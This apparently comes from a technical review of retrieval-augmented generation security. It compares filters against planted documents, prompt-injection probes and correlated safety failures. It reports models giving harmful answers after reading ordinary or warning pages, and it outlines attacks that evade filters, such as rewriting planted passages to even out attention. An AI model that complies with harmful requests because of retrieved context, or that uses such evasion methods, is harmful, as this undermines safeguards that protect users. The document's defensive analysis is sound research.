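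Passing the threshold doesn't immediately reverse the whole trust ranking, because the ranking also depends on source and relevance. When four of five documents were planted, a planted document ranked first on 32% of questions in Natural Questions, 63% in HotpotQA and 12% in MS MARCO. The planted documents were labelled as coming from an untrusted source, which helped the filter. A real operator would seldom have that information.

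The third layer gives the remaining documents to three models, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, and takes a vote. If too few agree, the system discards the least trusted third of the documents, searches again and holds a second vote. According to Mohanty and colleagues, the layers make each other worse at this step. The disagreement is a useful warning, but if the trust scores rank planted documents above genuine ones, the system responds by discarding genuine evidence.

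To examine the later layers more closely, they set the number of planted documents by hand and ran 100 questions at each level:

| Planted documents among five | Attack success | Average agreement between models | Questions on which the system discarded a genuine document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
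| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The last column doesn't fit their explanation very well. The system discarded genuine documents most often when there was no attack, and never when three or more documents were planted. Discarding genuine documents may have contributed to the six-point penalty on Natural Questions, but it cannot explain the high attack success in the lower half of this table. A simpler explanation is that both layers depended on a pool of text that was mostly false.

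An operator's search settings can also raise the planted share. Large collections need approximate search, which sometimes misses a genuine document. At the fastest setting Mohanty and colleagues tried, the search found only 72% of the documents it should have. They calculate that one planted document among five would then have an effective share of 0.263, past the threshold for Natural Questions.

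### Shared input and shared blindness

A retrieval filter and a generator can both fail on the same planted document for either of two reasons. They may share a learned weakness, such as a tendency to trust confident prose, or the text they both receive may be so one-sided that it would mislead even models with quite different weaknesses. Replacing one of the models may fix the first problem, but fixing the second requires giving them different evidence.

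TriShieldRAG's failure seems to come mainly from shared input. Source labels and word counts carry 80% of the weight in the trust score. Only the relevance term depends on a trained model, the search's text encoder, which is not one of the three language models that vote on the answer. Those three came from different companies and behaved differently when the text supported more than one answer. Their agreement fell to 0.84 with three or four planted documents and returned to 0.96 only when all five were planted. On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out that the evidence conflicted, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

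The three models may still share a tendency to trust supplied text over what they already know. One question is which ocean the Titanic sank in, and a model that has learned the answer could reject five documents that name the Pacific. When all three models repeat the false answer anyway, this tendency may be the reason. Mohanty and colleagues didn't ask the models to answer without documents, so their results can't show how often it was.

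When the share of planted documents varies, φ can be high even between components with no common weakness. Suppose two components each fail 13% of the time when one document in five is planted and 99% of the time when all five are, and that their failures are independent at each planted share. If both situations are equally common, each component fails 56% of the time overall. If their failures were also independent overall, they would fail together 31% of the time. They actually fail together 50% of the time, which gives a φ of 0.75. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the planted share makes some inputs harder than others for every component. A tester looking for common weaknesses should therefore calculate φ separately for each planted share.

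Reading each document separately can reduce the effect of pooled text. Lu and Zhang had the lenient Qwen system make one forecast for each kept article and one with no article, then take the median. Without an attack, this improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. With one planted article per question, the forecast moved by only 2.8 points, and 18% of eligible forecasts crossed 50%, not far above the 12% to 13% that did so by chance.

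Separate reading helped less against five planted articles. They moved forecasts by 13.2 points, compared with 21.5 when the model read everything together, and 52% of eligible forecasts crossed 50%, compared with 74%. The final forecast is the median of seven, the fourth in order, so one extreme value can move it by at most one place, but five forecasts from planted articles can determine it. Separate reading, including versions with mathematical guarantees, therefore depends on keeping planted documents in the minority, and a filter that raises their share undermines it.

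Pipelines can also separate the evidence used at different steps. *ShieldRAG* (2026) drafts several possible answers from the first set of retrieved documents, then searches for evidence about them. It excludes the documents behind the drafts from this second search, so the drafts aren't checked against their own sources. In tests with five planted documents per question, this exclusion helped more than the system's filter, which looks for odd patterns of word overlap between documents and the question. Attack success was 5% for the full system, 12% without the filter, and 19% without the exclusion.

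Another option is to give the filter information that the generator ignores. Lu and Zhang attached different publisher names to the same planted articles, which moved the forecasts by about 21 points whether they were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure site. A list of allowed publishers, applied before any articles reached the model, reduced the effect of those from unknown sites to roughly zero. The full effect returned when the attacker falsified the publisher's name. A source check can therefore block articles that would sway the generator, but only if the operator can verify the source.

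### Published figures for deployed systems

Developers of commercial AI systems have published some tests with and without a screening layer, but these mostly concern prompt injection, in which a web page, email or file contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if the AI agent follows them. Like a retrieval filter, the screening layer sits between outside text and the model. But following a hidden instruction is a different failure from accepting a false claim, so the attack success rates are little evidence of how systems handle planted falsehoods.

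The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. Anthropic uses screening components, which it calls probes, to inspect the results of searches and other tools before the model acts on them. For coding tasks, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. These are the results for the stronger of two versions of the attacker, with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

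| Model | Attack success without probes | Attack success with probes | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 81% |

The probes helped Opus 5 far more than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 was much safer than Opus 5 without them, but the two differed little with them. The attacks that still worked on Sonnet 5 may have been subtle ones that the probes also tended to miss, which would mean that the probes' failures and Sonnet 5's were positively correlated. The probes may also have worked differently for each model.

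These figures are not enough to choose between such explanations. They include the model's miss rate and the joint failure rate, but not the share of all attacks that the probes missed, including attacks the model would have resisted. If the probes missed 81% of all attacks on Sonnet 5, their misses were independent of the model's and φ was 0. If they missed only the 15.8% that got past both layers, φ was 0.88. For Fable 5.1, the corresponding values of φ are 0 and 0.33. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the probes' overall miss rate for each model.

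Screening helped less against an attacker who could make many attempts. The probes cut the success rate of individual attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without probes. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Gray Swan's attacker had also trained on the scenarios in the test, an advantage a real attacker would usually lack.

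The results varied by task as well. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded both with and without probes, too few to show any benefit. In web browsing, 2.6% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none of 1,100 succeeded with the strongest set of safeguards. That set adds a classifier that checks the agent's actions, so the result doesn't show what the probes contributed.

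Anthropic says that an attack would have to defeat the probes and the action classifier "independently". The probes inspect incoming text and the classifier inspects outgoing actions, which is a good reason to expect less overlap in what they miss. But having to get past both does not make their misses statistically independent, and a combined result of zero can't test whether they are. The attackers had also developed the browsing attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how the safeguards would perform against attacks designed to beat them.

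Earlier browsing figures from Anthropic show how much the quality of a screening layer matters. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with an improved set. The older set stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

Two safeguards also interacted in the Fable 5.1 tests. When a separate classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk, it can pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test without probes, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was among them, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier may have diverted the most effective attacks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. On a separate benchmark of existing attacks, success was about equally rare whichever model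 answered.

Still, a safeguard against one danger had sent requests to a model more vulnerable to another. Anthropic says it is working on these interactions. Testing the classifier or Fable 5.1 alone would not have revealed the problem.

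## Tests with ordinary documents and no attacker

A RAG system can also fail when no attacker has planted documents. The retrieved passages may be true and harmless, so a filter is right to keep them all, but the generator may still give an answer it would have refused to give without them.

### Harmful answers from Wikipedia paragraphs

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest. The models should have refused every question in both settings. They used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers.

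Eight of the eleven models were markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. To find out whether the retrieved paragraphs were the cause, An and colleagues had two models check each set of five for a harmful answer to the question, and reviewed the flagged sets by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With harmless paragraphs | With a harmful answer among the paragraphs |
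|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Harmful paragraphs had a stronger effect than harmless ones, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed harmless paragraphs. So a filter that removed every harmful paragraph and nothing else would have left most of those unsafe answers in place.

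In a sample of these answers, An and colleagues found two patterns. Sometimes the model used the information for a new purpose. For example, it used an article about police putting GPS trackers on fleeing cars to write advice on using GPS to get away. In other cases it added harmful details from its own memory, although the instructions told it to use only the documents. They suspect that the model's tendency to refuse doesn't carry over because summarising sources is too unlike the situations in safety training. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents generally made it worse.

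Gemma-7B is an apparent exception, but probably not a reassuring one, because it may have avoided harmful answers mainly by being bad at the task. It refused 22% of a set of innocent questions even though the paragraphs contained the answers.

The exact rates may be unreliable for two reasons. A set counted as harmful only if both checking models flagged it, so some harmful paragraphs may have ended up in the harmless group. The 16 risk categories also include legal advice, financial advice and political campaigning, and whether an answer in these categories is unsafe depends on the setting.

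### Changing one thing about the documents at a time

The first experiment used a search engine to choose the documents, so it could not separate the effect of having documents from the effect of their topic or content. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, random Wikipedia articles, articles on the topic that did not contain the answer, and an article that contained at least part of the answer. A response counted as unsafe if two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

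All five models gave unsafe answers most often when an article contained the answer, and least often with random articles. With on-topic articles that lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, though still very safe overall, and Qwen2.5-7B was clearly less safe.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often each model supplied the specific harmful information that the question asked for:

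| Model | No documents | Random | On topic, no answer | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

By this measure, on-topic articles hardly affected Qwen. Much of the extra harm the classifiers found must therefore have been something other than the expected answer. In one case, Qwen refused outright to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given on-topic articles, it said they lacked the details but listed steps anyway. Given random articles, it also said they lacked the details, but it listed no steps.

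The benchmark confirms that harmless documents can lead a model to give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse to give, but this happened clearly in only one of the five models. This corrects the impression that retrieval generally has this effect. The two experiments' results may differ because of their questions. An and colleagues included requests to write something, such as a misleading speech, which a model can do without finding any particular fact. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out such requests and asked for specific information, and they were stricter about removing documents that gave part of the answer.

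*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) attributes the loss of safety to the presence of retrieved context, rather than to how much the system retrieves or how accurately. The random articles are also evidence against this broader claim, because they should have made the models somewhat less safe if presence were enough. But the models were instructed to use only the documents, and many refused because they could not find the answer in an unrelated article, such as one about birds. These refusals make the system safer, but they don't show that the model recognised a harmful request.

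The articles that did contain answers also came from Wikipedia. Most people read an article about a wartime bomb as history, but someone who asks how to build one can use it as instructions. A filter that judges only the article can't distinguish between these readers.

### Pages that warn against the harm

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and graded each page on a scale from opposing the harmful act to enabling it. Eight open models fetched a page and then answered the request. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

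Without a page, the average score was 1.80. Pages that helped with the request raised it to 2.91, and pages that argued or warned against the act raised it to 2.25. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuation and reporting incidents, which contained no threats. Off-topic pages left the average nearly unchanged, at 1.72.

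Nawal and colleagues think the topic itself brings out harmful knowledge that the model already has. In their tests, the model refused again when they hid the topic's key terms, even though the page still opposed the act.

Some models are much more prone to this than others, and the differences are fairly consistent across the two experiments. Opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 2.90, the second-largest increase of the eight and only slightly smaller than Qwen2.5-14B's. They had no clear effect on Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-3-12B, which were also stable with on-topic articles in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Among closed models, the increase was under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two versions of Gemini.

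The order of events also affected the outcome. When a model fetched the page for a harmless instruction and received the harmful request only afterwards, the average score across all kinds of page was 2.44 instead of 2.66. The page and the harmful request were the same in both cases, so judging the page alone could not have predicted the difference.

Llama Guard 3 did badly when it judged pages one by one, flagging 39.4% of the most helpful pages and 18.8% of the opposing ones. A better classifier might flag more of the helpful pages, but there would be no good reason for it to flag a page about fire safety. When Llama Guard 3 judged the request and the page together, it flagged 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of the 488 harmless pairs. With a neutral request to summarise the same pages, the rate dropped to 35.0%. This isn't necessarily a failure, since many of those summaries might be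 harmless, but it suggests that the classifier's decisions depended mostly on the request.

Checking the finished answer covers more, because the answer depends on the question, the passages and the model. When Nawal and colleagues put Llama Guard 3 after the generator, the share of answers scoring 3 or more fell from 47.1% to 5.1%, but the false-positive rate was 21% to 25%.

### Why φ does not reveal a coverage gap

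A correlated miss occurs when the filter and the generator both fail to stop a bad passage that each was supposed to stop. These experiments show a gap in coverage instead, because the filter makes no mistake and the harm arises from a combination it never judges.

The Wikipedia experiment gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Out of 10,000 harmful questions, about 530 would bring up a paragraph with a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B would answer 167 of those unsafely. The other 9,470 would bring up only harmless paragraphs and lead to 748 unsafe answers. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the harmful paragraphs and its misses are independent of the model's (φ = 0). Even if the model answered safely every time the filter removed something, 17 of the 167 unsafe answers would remain, along with all 748 of the others. The total would fall from 915 to 765, or by 16%.

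A test of φ uses only bad passages, so it would cover the 530 questions and leave out the other 9,470. Adding the harmless paragraphs would not help much. If the tester counted each of them as a miss because the filter let it through, φ over all 10,000 questions would be −0.17. It would be negative only because the filter lets everything through in the cases where the model fails less often, not because the two layers complement each other, as a negative value normally suggests. On the harmless paragraphs alone, φ is undefined because the filter's result never varies, so the formula divides zero by zero.

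The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A filter from another developer may reduce correlated misses, but it will not catch the 748 answers if it also checks only passages. An operator can find these failures by running the whole system on harmful questions with ordinary documents and counting the unsafe answers, whether or not any passage was bad.

### A medical filter trained on experts' labels

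Ordinary documents can also make answers wrong. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine answers to 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of a medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages. Only 22% of the passages supported any essential part of the correct answer. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell six percentage points from 68%.

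Models can give wrong answers even when the retrieved passages are not false. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy because the search had returned pages about her. GPT-4o at first correctly treated a hormone level of 28 as normal, then called it abnormal after reading a passage that gave 25 as the upper limit in a different context. A relevance filter could easily remove the comic-book pages, but the hormone passage would be harder to filter out because it is on topic and its limit is correct for some patients.

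Kim and colleagues built a filter by training Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 pairs of questions and passages that the experts had labelled. They compared it with two untrained models, using precision $P$ (the share of kept passages that are relevant), recall $R$ (the share of relevant passages that the filter keeps) and a score that combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The average question had about 3.5 relevant and 12.5 irrelevant passages, so these rates also show roughly how many of each a filter would keep.

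| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 | Relevant passages kept, of 3.5 | Irrelevant passages kept, of 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.592 | 0.657 | 0.623 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.483 | 0.566 | 0.521 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 0.697 | 0.324 | 0.442 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

GPT-4o has the lowest F1 score. It lets through the fewest irrelevant passages, but only by discarding two-thirds of the useful ones. The trained filter is a better compromise, though it still discards a third of the useful passages, and two in five of the passages it keeps are irrelevant.

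The filter's effect on final answers was modest. On five sets of medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.9% on average without retrieval, 56.0% with ordinary retrieval and 57.8% with the filter added. For Llama-3.1-70B, the scores were 66.0%, 66.7% and 67.0%. With the filter, the smaller model gained 6.6 points on one set and lost 4.0 on another. Part of the benefit may come from the replacement passages rather than the removals, because the filter worked through the top 256 search results and could replace those it dropped.

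The experiment did not isolate the harm from wrongly dropping good evidence, but the experts' ratings suggest that it can be considerable. When Llama-3.1-8B cited a retrieved passage that supported an essential fact, retrieval raised the share of such facts in its answers from 50.5% to 56.9%. When no retrieved passage supported the fact, retrieval lowered the share from 51.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with smaller changes. A model that receives passages on other matters seems to leave out things it would have said without them. So a filter that drops the one useful passage and keeps a few useless ones may leave the user worse off than no retrieval at all. Kim and colleagues avoided the worst of this when the filter rejected everything, because the model then answered without passages.

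The filter also helped less when models could already answer the questions without retrieval. In a later revision, Kim and colleagues combined it with a second technique, which uses the model's draft answer as the search query, and tested nine models. The combination raised Llama-3.1-8B to 60.5%. GPT-5.4 was most accurate without retrieval, scoring 82.5%, compared with 79.9% with ordinary retrieval and 81.5% with the combination. However, exam questions mostly cover established knowledge, and a model without retrieval cannot answer questions about a drug approved after its training.

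## Comparisons of filter designs by what they share with the generator

The medical filter learned from experts' labels, but it was built on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that answered using the documents it selected. Other filters share more or less with their generators. Some use the generator's internal activity, some learn from its right and wrong answers, and a few involve no language model. The designs below are ordered from most shared to least. Their developers tested them with different attacks, generators and numbers of planted documents, so a lower attack rate does not show that one filter is better than another.

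### A filter that reads the generator's attention

When a language model produces a word, it gives each earlier word a numerical weight, called attention, that controls how much that word contributes. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, reasoned that one false passage can override nine true ones only by taking an unusual share of that weight. Their AV Filter has the generator answer from all the retrieved passages. It then adds up the attention $A(z_i)$ from the words of the answer to each passage $z_i$ and converts the totals to percentages:

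$$\text{share}(z_i) = 100 \cdot \frac{A(z_i)}{\sum_j A(z_j)}.$$

AV Filter removes the passage with the largest share whenever the variance of the shares exceeds 26.2, a limit estimated from clean search results, and then repeats the test. The variance is zero if ten passages get 10% each, and 36 if one gets 28% and the other nine get 8% each. In the main experiments, one passage in ten was planted, and the filter could remove at most one.

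AV Filter uses the generator's own computations to find passages with too much effect on the answer, whether or not they are believable. A filter that copied the generator's judgment would instead approve any passage that the generator accepts. AV Filter should therefore catch passages more easily when they mislead the generator, which would make the miss correlation, φ, low or even negative. Choudhary and colleagues report that AV Filter removed an average of 86% of the planted passages that had misled an undefended Mistral-7B or Llama 2 model. Checking the prediction also requires the removal rate for planted passages that had not misled the models, which they don't report, so φ remains unknown.

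The filter worked almost as well with another model's attention as with the generator's own. OpenAI does not reveal GPT-4o's attention, so Choudhary and colleagues used Mistral-7B's to protect it. Averaged over six combinations of attack and question set, attack success on GPT-4o fell from 23.8% to 6.9%. When they used Mistral-7B's attention to protect Mistral-7B itself, attack success fell from 24.1% to 6.1%.

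Choudhary and colleagues also built an attack against their own filter. It repeatedly rewrites a planted passage to even out the attention while keeping the false answer. It succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most, on questions chosen mainly because ordinary attacks had already worked on them. The attacker needed a copy of the generator, the other retrieved passages and about two to five hours of computing per question. These requirements are demanding, but because the filter is so close to the generator, a single copy of the generator was enough to test a passage against both.

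Even without an attacker, the filter removed at least one honest passage on about 24% of questions, and accuracy fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that when very few honest passages contain the answer, those passages may draw high attention and the filter may remove them. Attention may also be a poor sign of usefulness, even if it is a fair sign of an attacker's passages. In their study of which passages help which model, Zhang and colleagues found that ranking passages by attention put the helpful ones in a worse order than the original search had.

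### Filters that learn from a language model

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reranker*, trained a selector on the generator's successes and failures. The selector proposes a set of documents, and the generator answers several times from that set. The main part of the selector's reward depends on the share of correct answers, $\hat p$, and a target $c$:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\hat p}{c}, \frac{1-\hat p}{1-c}\right).$$

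With $c$ at 0.5, the reward is highest when the generator is right half the time, and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Sun and colleagues then train the generator on the selected sets and alternate between the two steps.

The selector is discarded after training and the generator then reads ordinary search results, so this is a way of training a generator, not a filter in the running system. Over seven question sets, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 26.9% with ordinary retrieval, 31.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 39.1% with the full method. Training the generator seems to have mattered more than training the selector. On three of the sets, the average fell from 44.2% to 36.8% without the generator's training and to 42.2% without the selector's.

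Such a selector may be a poor filter, because it can earn the maximum reward by choosing difficult but accurate documents or by including a false document that misleads the generator half the time. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier design that, unlike this selector, stayed in the running system. It was a search model trained to prefer passages that made the correct answer more probable. That reward at least discourages the model from choosing false passages, provided the training data contain some.

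*ShieldRAG* is deliberately designed to transfer language models' knowledge of harmful text to the search model. (A different system of the same name searches for evidence about its draft answers.) Its developers argue that large models can already recognize harmful text. GPT-4o rewrites toxic passages as harmless ones, and Llama-3-8B learns to do the reverse. A scorer learns to detect the toxic text that the Llama model produces, while the Llama model learns to make it subtler. The search model then trains on relevance and safety together, ranks documents by a combined score and discards those that look too toxic.

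GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, which supplied the training data, were also two of the five generators tested, so the results offer a rough check for shared failure. Averaged over seven collections, attack success with ShieldRAG in place was 0.3% for GPT-4o and 1.5% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.2% to 1.1% for the other three. Without the filter, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 60% of the time, so its slightly higher figure is not evidence that its link to the filter did harm. But these attacks used toxic documents. GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and the scorer would probably all treat a polite falsehood, such as Germain's hot-dog article, as harmless.

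FilterRAG uses a small language model as a stand-in for the generator. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had the small model draft an answer from each passage $d$ alone. They then counted how densely the passage uses words that resemble those in the question or the draft:

$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\text{occurrences of matching words in } d}{\text{number of different words in } d}.$$

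FilterRAG drops passages with a density of 0.2 or more, because planted ones tend to repeat the question and the false answer. A second version feeds density, perplexity and other statistics into a small classifier. The tests were artificially balanced, with two planted and two genuine passages for each question. An attacker who knew the formula could try padding a false passage with varied, unrelated words, which would lower its density.

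In the main tests of FilterRAG, Llama 3 drafted the answers and was also one of the four generators. On MS MARCO, attack success with FilterRAG was 43% for Llama 3 and 9% for GPT-4. With no planted passages, these models gave the attacker's answer 31% and 5% of the time, so the excess was 12 points when Llama 3 served in both roles and 4 points when GPT-4 was the generator. This difference may not reflect shared failure, because on HotpotQA the excess was 7 points for Llama 3 and zero for GPT-4 even though the filter had removed every planted passage. Something else must have raised Llama 3's rate on HotpotQA, perhaps the loss of useful passages, and it may have done so on MS MARCO as well.

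### Filters that take nothing from the generator

Attackers often insert odd words into a document so that it matches the questions they expect. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that looks for those words. GMTP finds up to ten words that contributed most to the match between question and document and hides them one at a time. BERT, a small model trained to fill in blanks, estimates the probability of each hidden word. GMTP averages the five lowest probabilities and drops the document if the average is less than a tenth of the usual value for relevant documents. On Natural Questions (NQ), this average was 29% for relevant documents and 0.02% for documents planted by the PoisonedRAG attack.

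However, GMTP and the generator may still fail on the same inputs, even though they share no components. GMTP detects how a document got into the search results, not whether its claims are false. Kim and colleagues say that it may struggle with naturally written false documents, which they did not test. Those may well be the documents most likely to mislead a generator.

Checks on provenance, the record of where a document came from, have as little in common with a language model as Yang's text patterns do, but few researchers work on them. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 attacks tampered with the collection before any search, but only four of 56 defences worked mainly at that point, by tracking provenance, protecting the collection or repairing it. Nearly half of the attacks, but only two of the defences, were aimed at more than a fixed list of questions. A provenance check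 can reject a document once, whatever question would later have retrieved it.

| Design | What it shares with the generator | Reported effect | Test against an attacker who knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV Filter | Its attention, or a similar model's | Mistral-7B: attack success 24.1% to 6.1% | Yes, 22% success on average |
| Selector by Sun and colleagues | Its record of right and wrong answers | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy 26.9% to 39.1%, no attack | Not in the main tests |
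| ShieldRAG | In some tests, a model that made its training data | Llama-3-8B on NQ: attack success 83.2% to 1.0% | No |
| FilterRAG | In some tests, the model that drafts answers | GPT-4 on MS MARCO: attack success 82.4% to 9.0% | Not in the main tests |
| GMTP | At most, similar training text | Llama 2 on NQ: attack success 80.0% to 3.5% | Not in the main tests |
| List of allowed publishers (Lu and Zhang) | Nothing | Shift in forecasts from about 21 points to roughly zero for unknown sites | Yes, failed when the attacker forged the publisher's name |

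### What a closer fit gains

The argument for using a filter close to the generator is that it improves answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, each model did best with the passages that had turned its own wrong answers into right ones. The table compares that advantage, measured as accuracy on NQ, with the results when models selected passages without knowing the correct answers and then exchanged their selections.

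| Answering model | Passages that help it | Passages that help another model | Its own selections | Another model's selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 64.4% to 65.9% | 59.0% | 59.8% to 60.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 55.0% to 60.6% | 58.6% | 57.4% to 58.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.8% | 60.9% to 66.8% | 61.4% | 60.8% to 61.6% |

Choosing passages to suit the model adds 10 to 20 points when it is known exactly which passages help. Part of that gap probably comes from how "helpful" is defined. A passage counts as helpful only if the model fails without it, so the set is empty for any question the model can already answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 36% of the NQ questions unaided, and Qwen3-8B only 25%. When Qwen3-8B receives one of Llama's empty sets, it presumably has to answer from memory, which it does less well than Llama. This would explain why Qwen3-8B did worst with Llama's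 sets.

The two right-hand columns matter more to an operator, since a real filter does not have the correct answers. In those columns, the advantage of a matched selector is at most about one point and sometimes negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that present methods find generally useful passages rather than ones suited to a particular model. A designer who chooses a filter from another family therefore loses very little accuracy today, although better methods might increase that loss.

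The evidence for using a filter unrelated to the generator comes mostly from experiments outside retrieval. Prompts that defeated distilled students worked better on their teachers, jet classifiers repeated their own teachers' mistakes, and the monitors that read Gemma's internal activity had the highest correlations with its failures. Unlike these experiments, the retrieval tests used planted documents, but they were not designed to isolate the effect of a filter being related to its generator. Filtering with Mistral-7B's attention protected GPT-4o about as well as it protected Mistral-7B, and neither ShieldRAG nor FilterRAG shows clearly worse results when the filter and generator share a model.

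The two arguments also concern different kinds of closeness. The warnings from distillation apply most directly to a filter that has learned to judge passages the way the generator does, and less clearly to AV Filter, which treats a passage as suspicious if it strongly affects the generator. Nobody has compared matched and unmatched versions of any of these filters on both accuracy and φ.

### Answering from each passage separately

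RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the generator unchanged but has it read each retrieved passage separately. In the keyword version, as Choudhary and colleagues describe it, the generator answers the question once from each passage. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in more than $t$ answers, where $t$ is the largest number of planted passages the designer expects. The generator then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords.

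The guarantee holds because each planted passage can change only one of the separate answers. If there are at most $t$ planted passages, a keyword that appears only in their answers can be counted at most $t$ times, whatever the attacker writes. A keyword that more than $t$ honest passages support will survive. The argument allows every planted passage to mislead the model, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how easily the model is misled, but it does require that few passages are planted.

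Choudhary and colleagues give the example of a question about how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona were complete. The correct answer was 5, and the attacker wanted 3. Suppose the search returns ten passages, two of which are honest but contain no answer:

| Planted passages, answering 3 | Honest passages answering 5 | Honest passages with no answer | Limit $t$ | Keywords kept |
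|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 and 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | Neither |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

In the second row, the attacker has exceeded the limit, so the false keyword passes along with the true one. In the third row, the planted passages stay within the limit and are a minority of the ten passages, but not of the eight that answer the question. No keyword passes, so RobustRAG goes back to using all the keywords. Even if every honest passage gave the correct answer, $t$ could not usefully exceed four, because $10-t$ has to be greater than $t$.

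Kim and colleagues tested RobustRAG outside these conditions, planting five documents for each question and retrieving ten. Attack success on NQ fell only from 80% to 54%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which does not cover a retrieved set that is half false. Lu and Zhang's separate forecasts weakened similarly when they planted five articles instead of one.

RobustRAG has trouble with questions that need facts from several documents, even when only one passage is planted. On HotpotQA, each honest passage alone is usually insufficient, so the model replies that it doesn't know, while a planted passage can contain a complete false answer. The keyword from that answer appears only once, so a limit of one would normally exclude it, but the fallback restores it because there are no other keywords. In tests by Choudhary and colleagues with one planted passage in ten, attacks on Mistral-7B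 succeeded 25% of the time on HotpotQA and 10% on NQ. RobustRAG also has to run the model once for every passage, which takes about ten times as much compute here.

A filter can help or harm such a system. In the second row of the example, removing one planted passage would bring the attack back within the limit. In the first row, removing four of the honest passages whose answer is 5 would leave two answers on each side, and neither keyword would pass.

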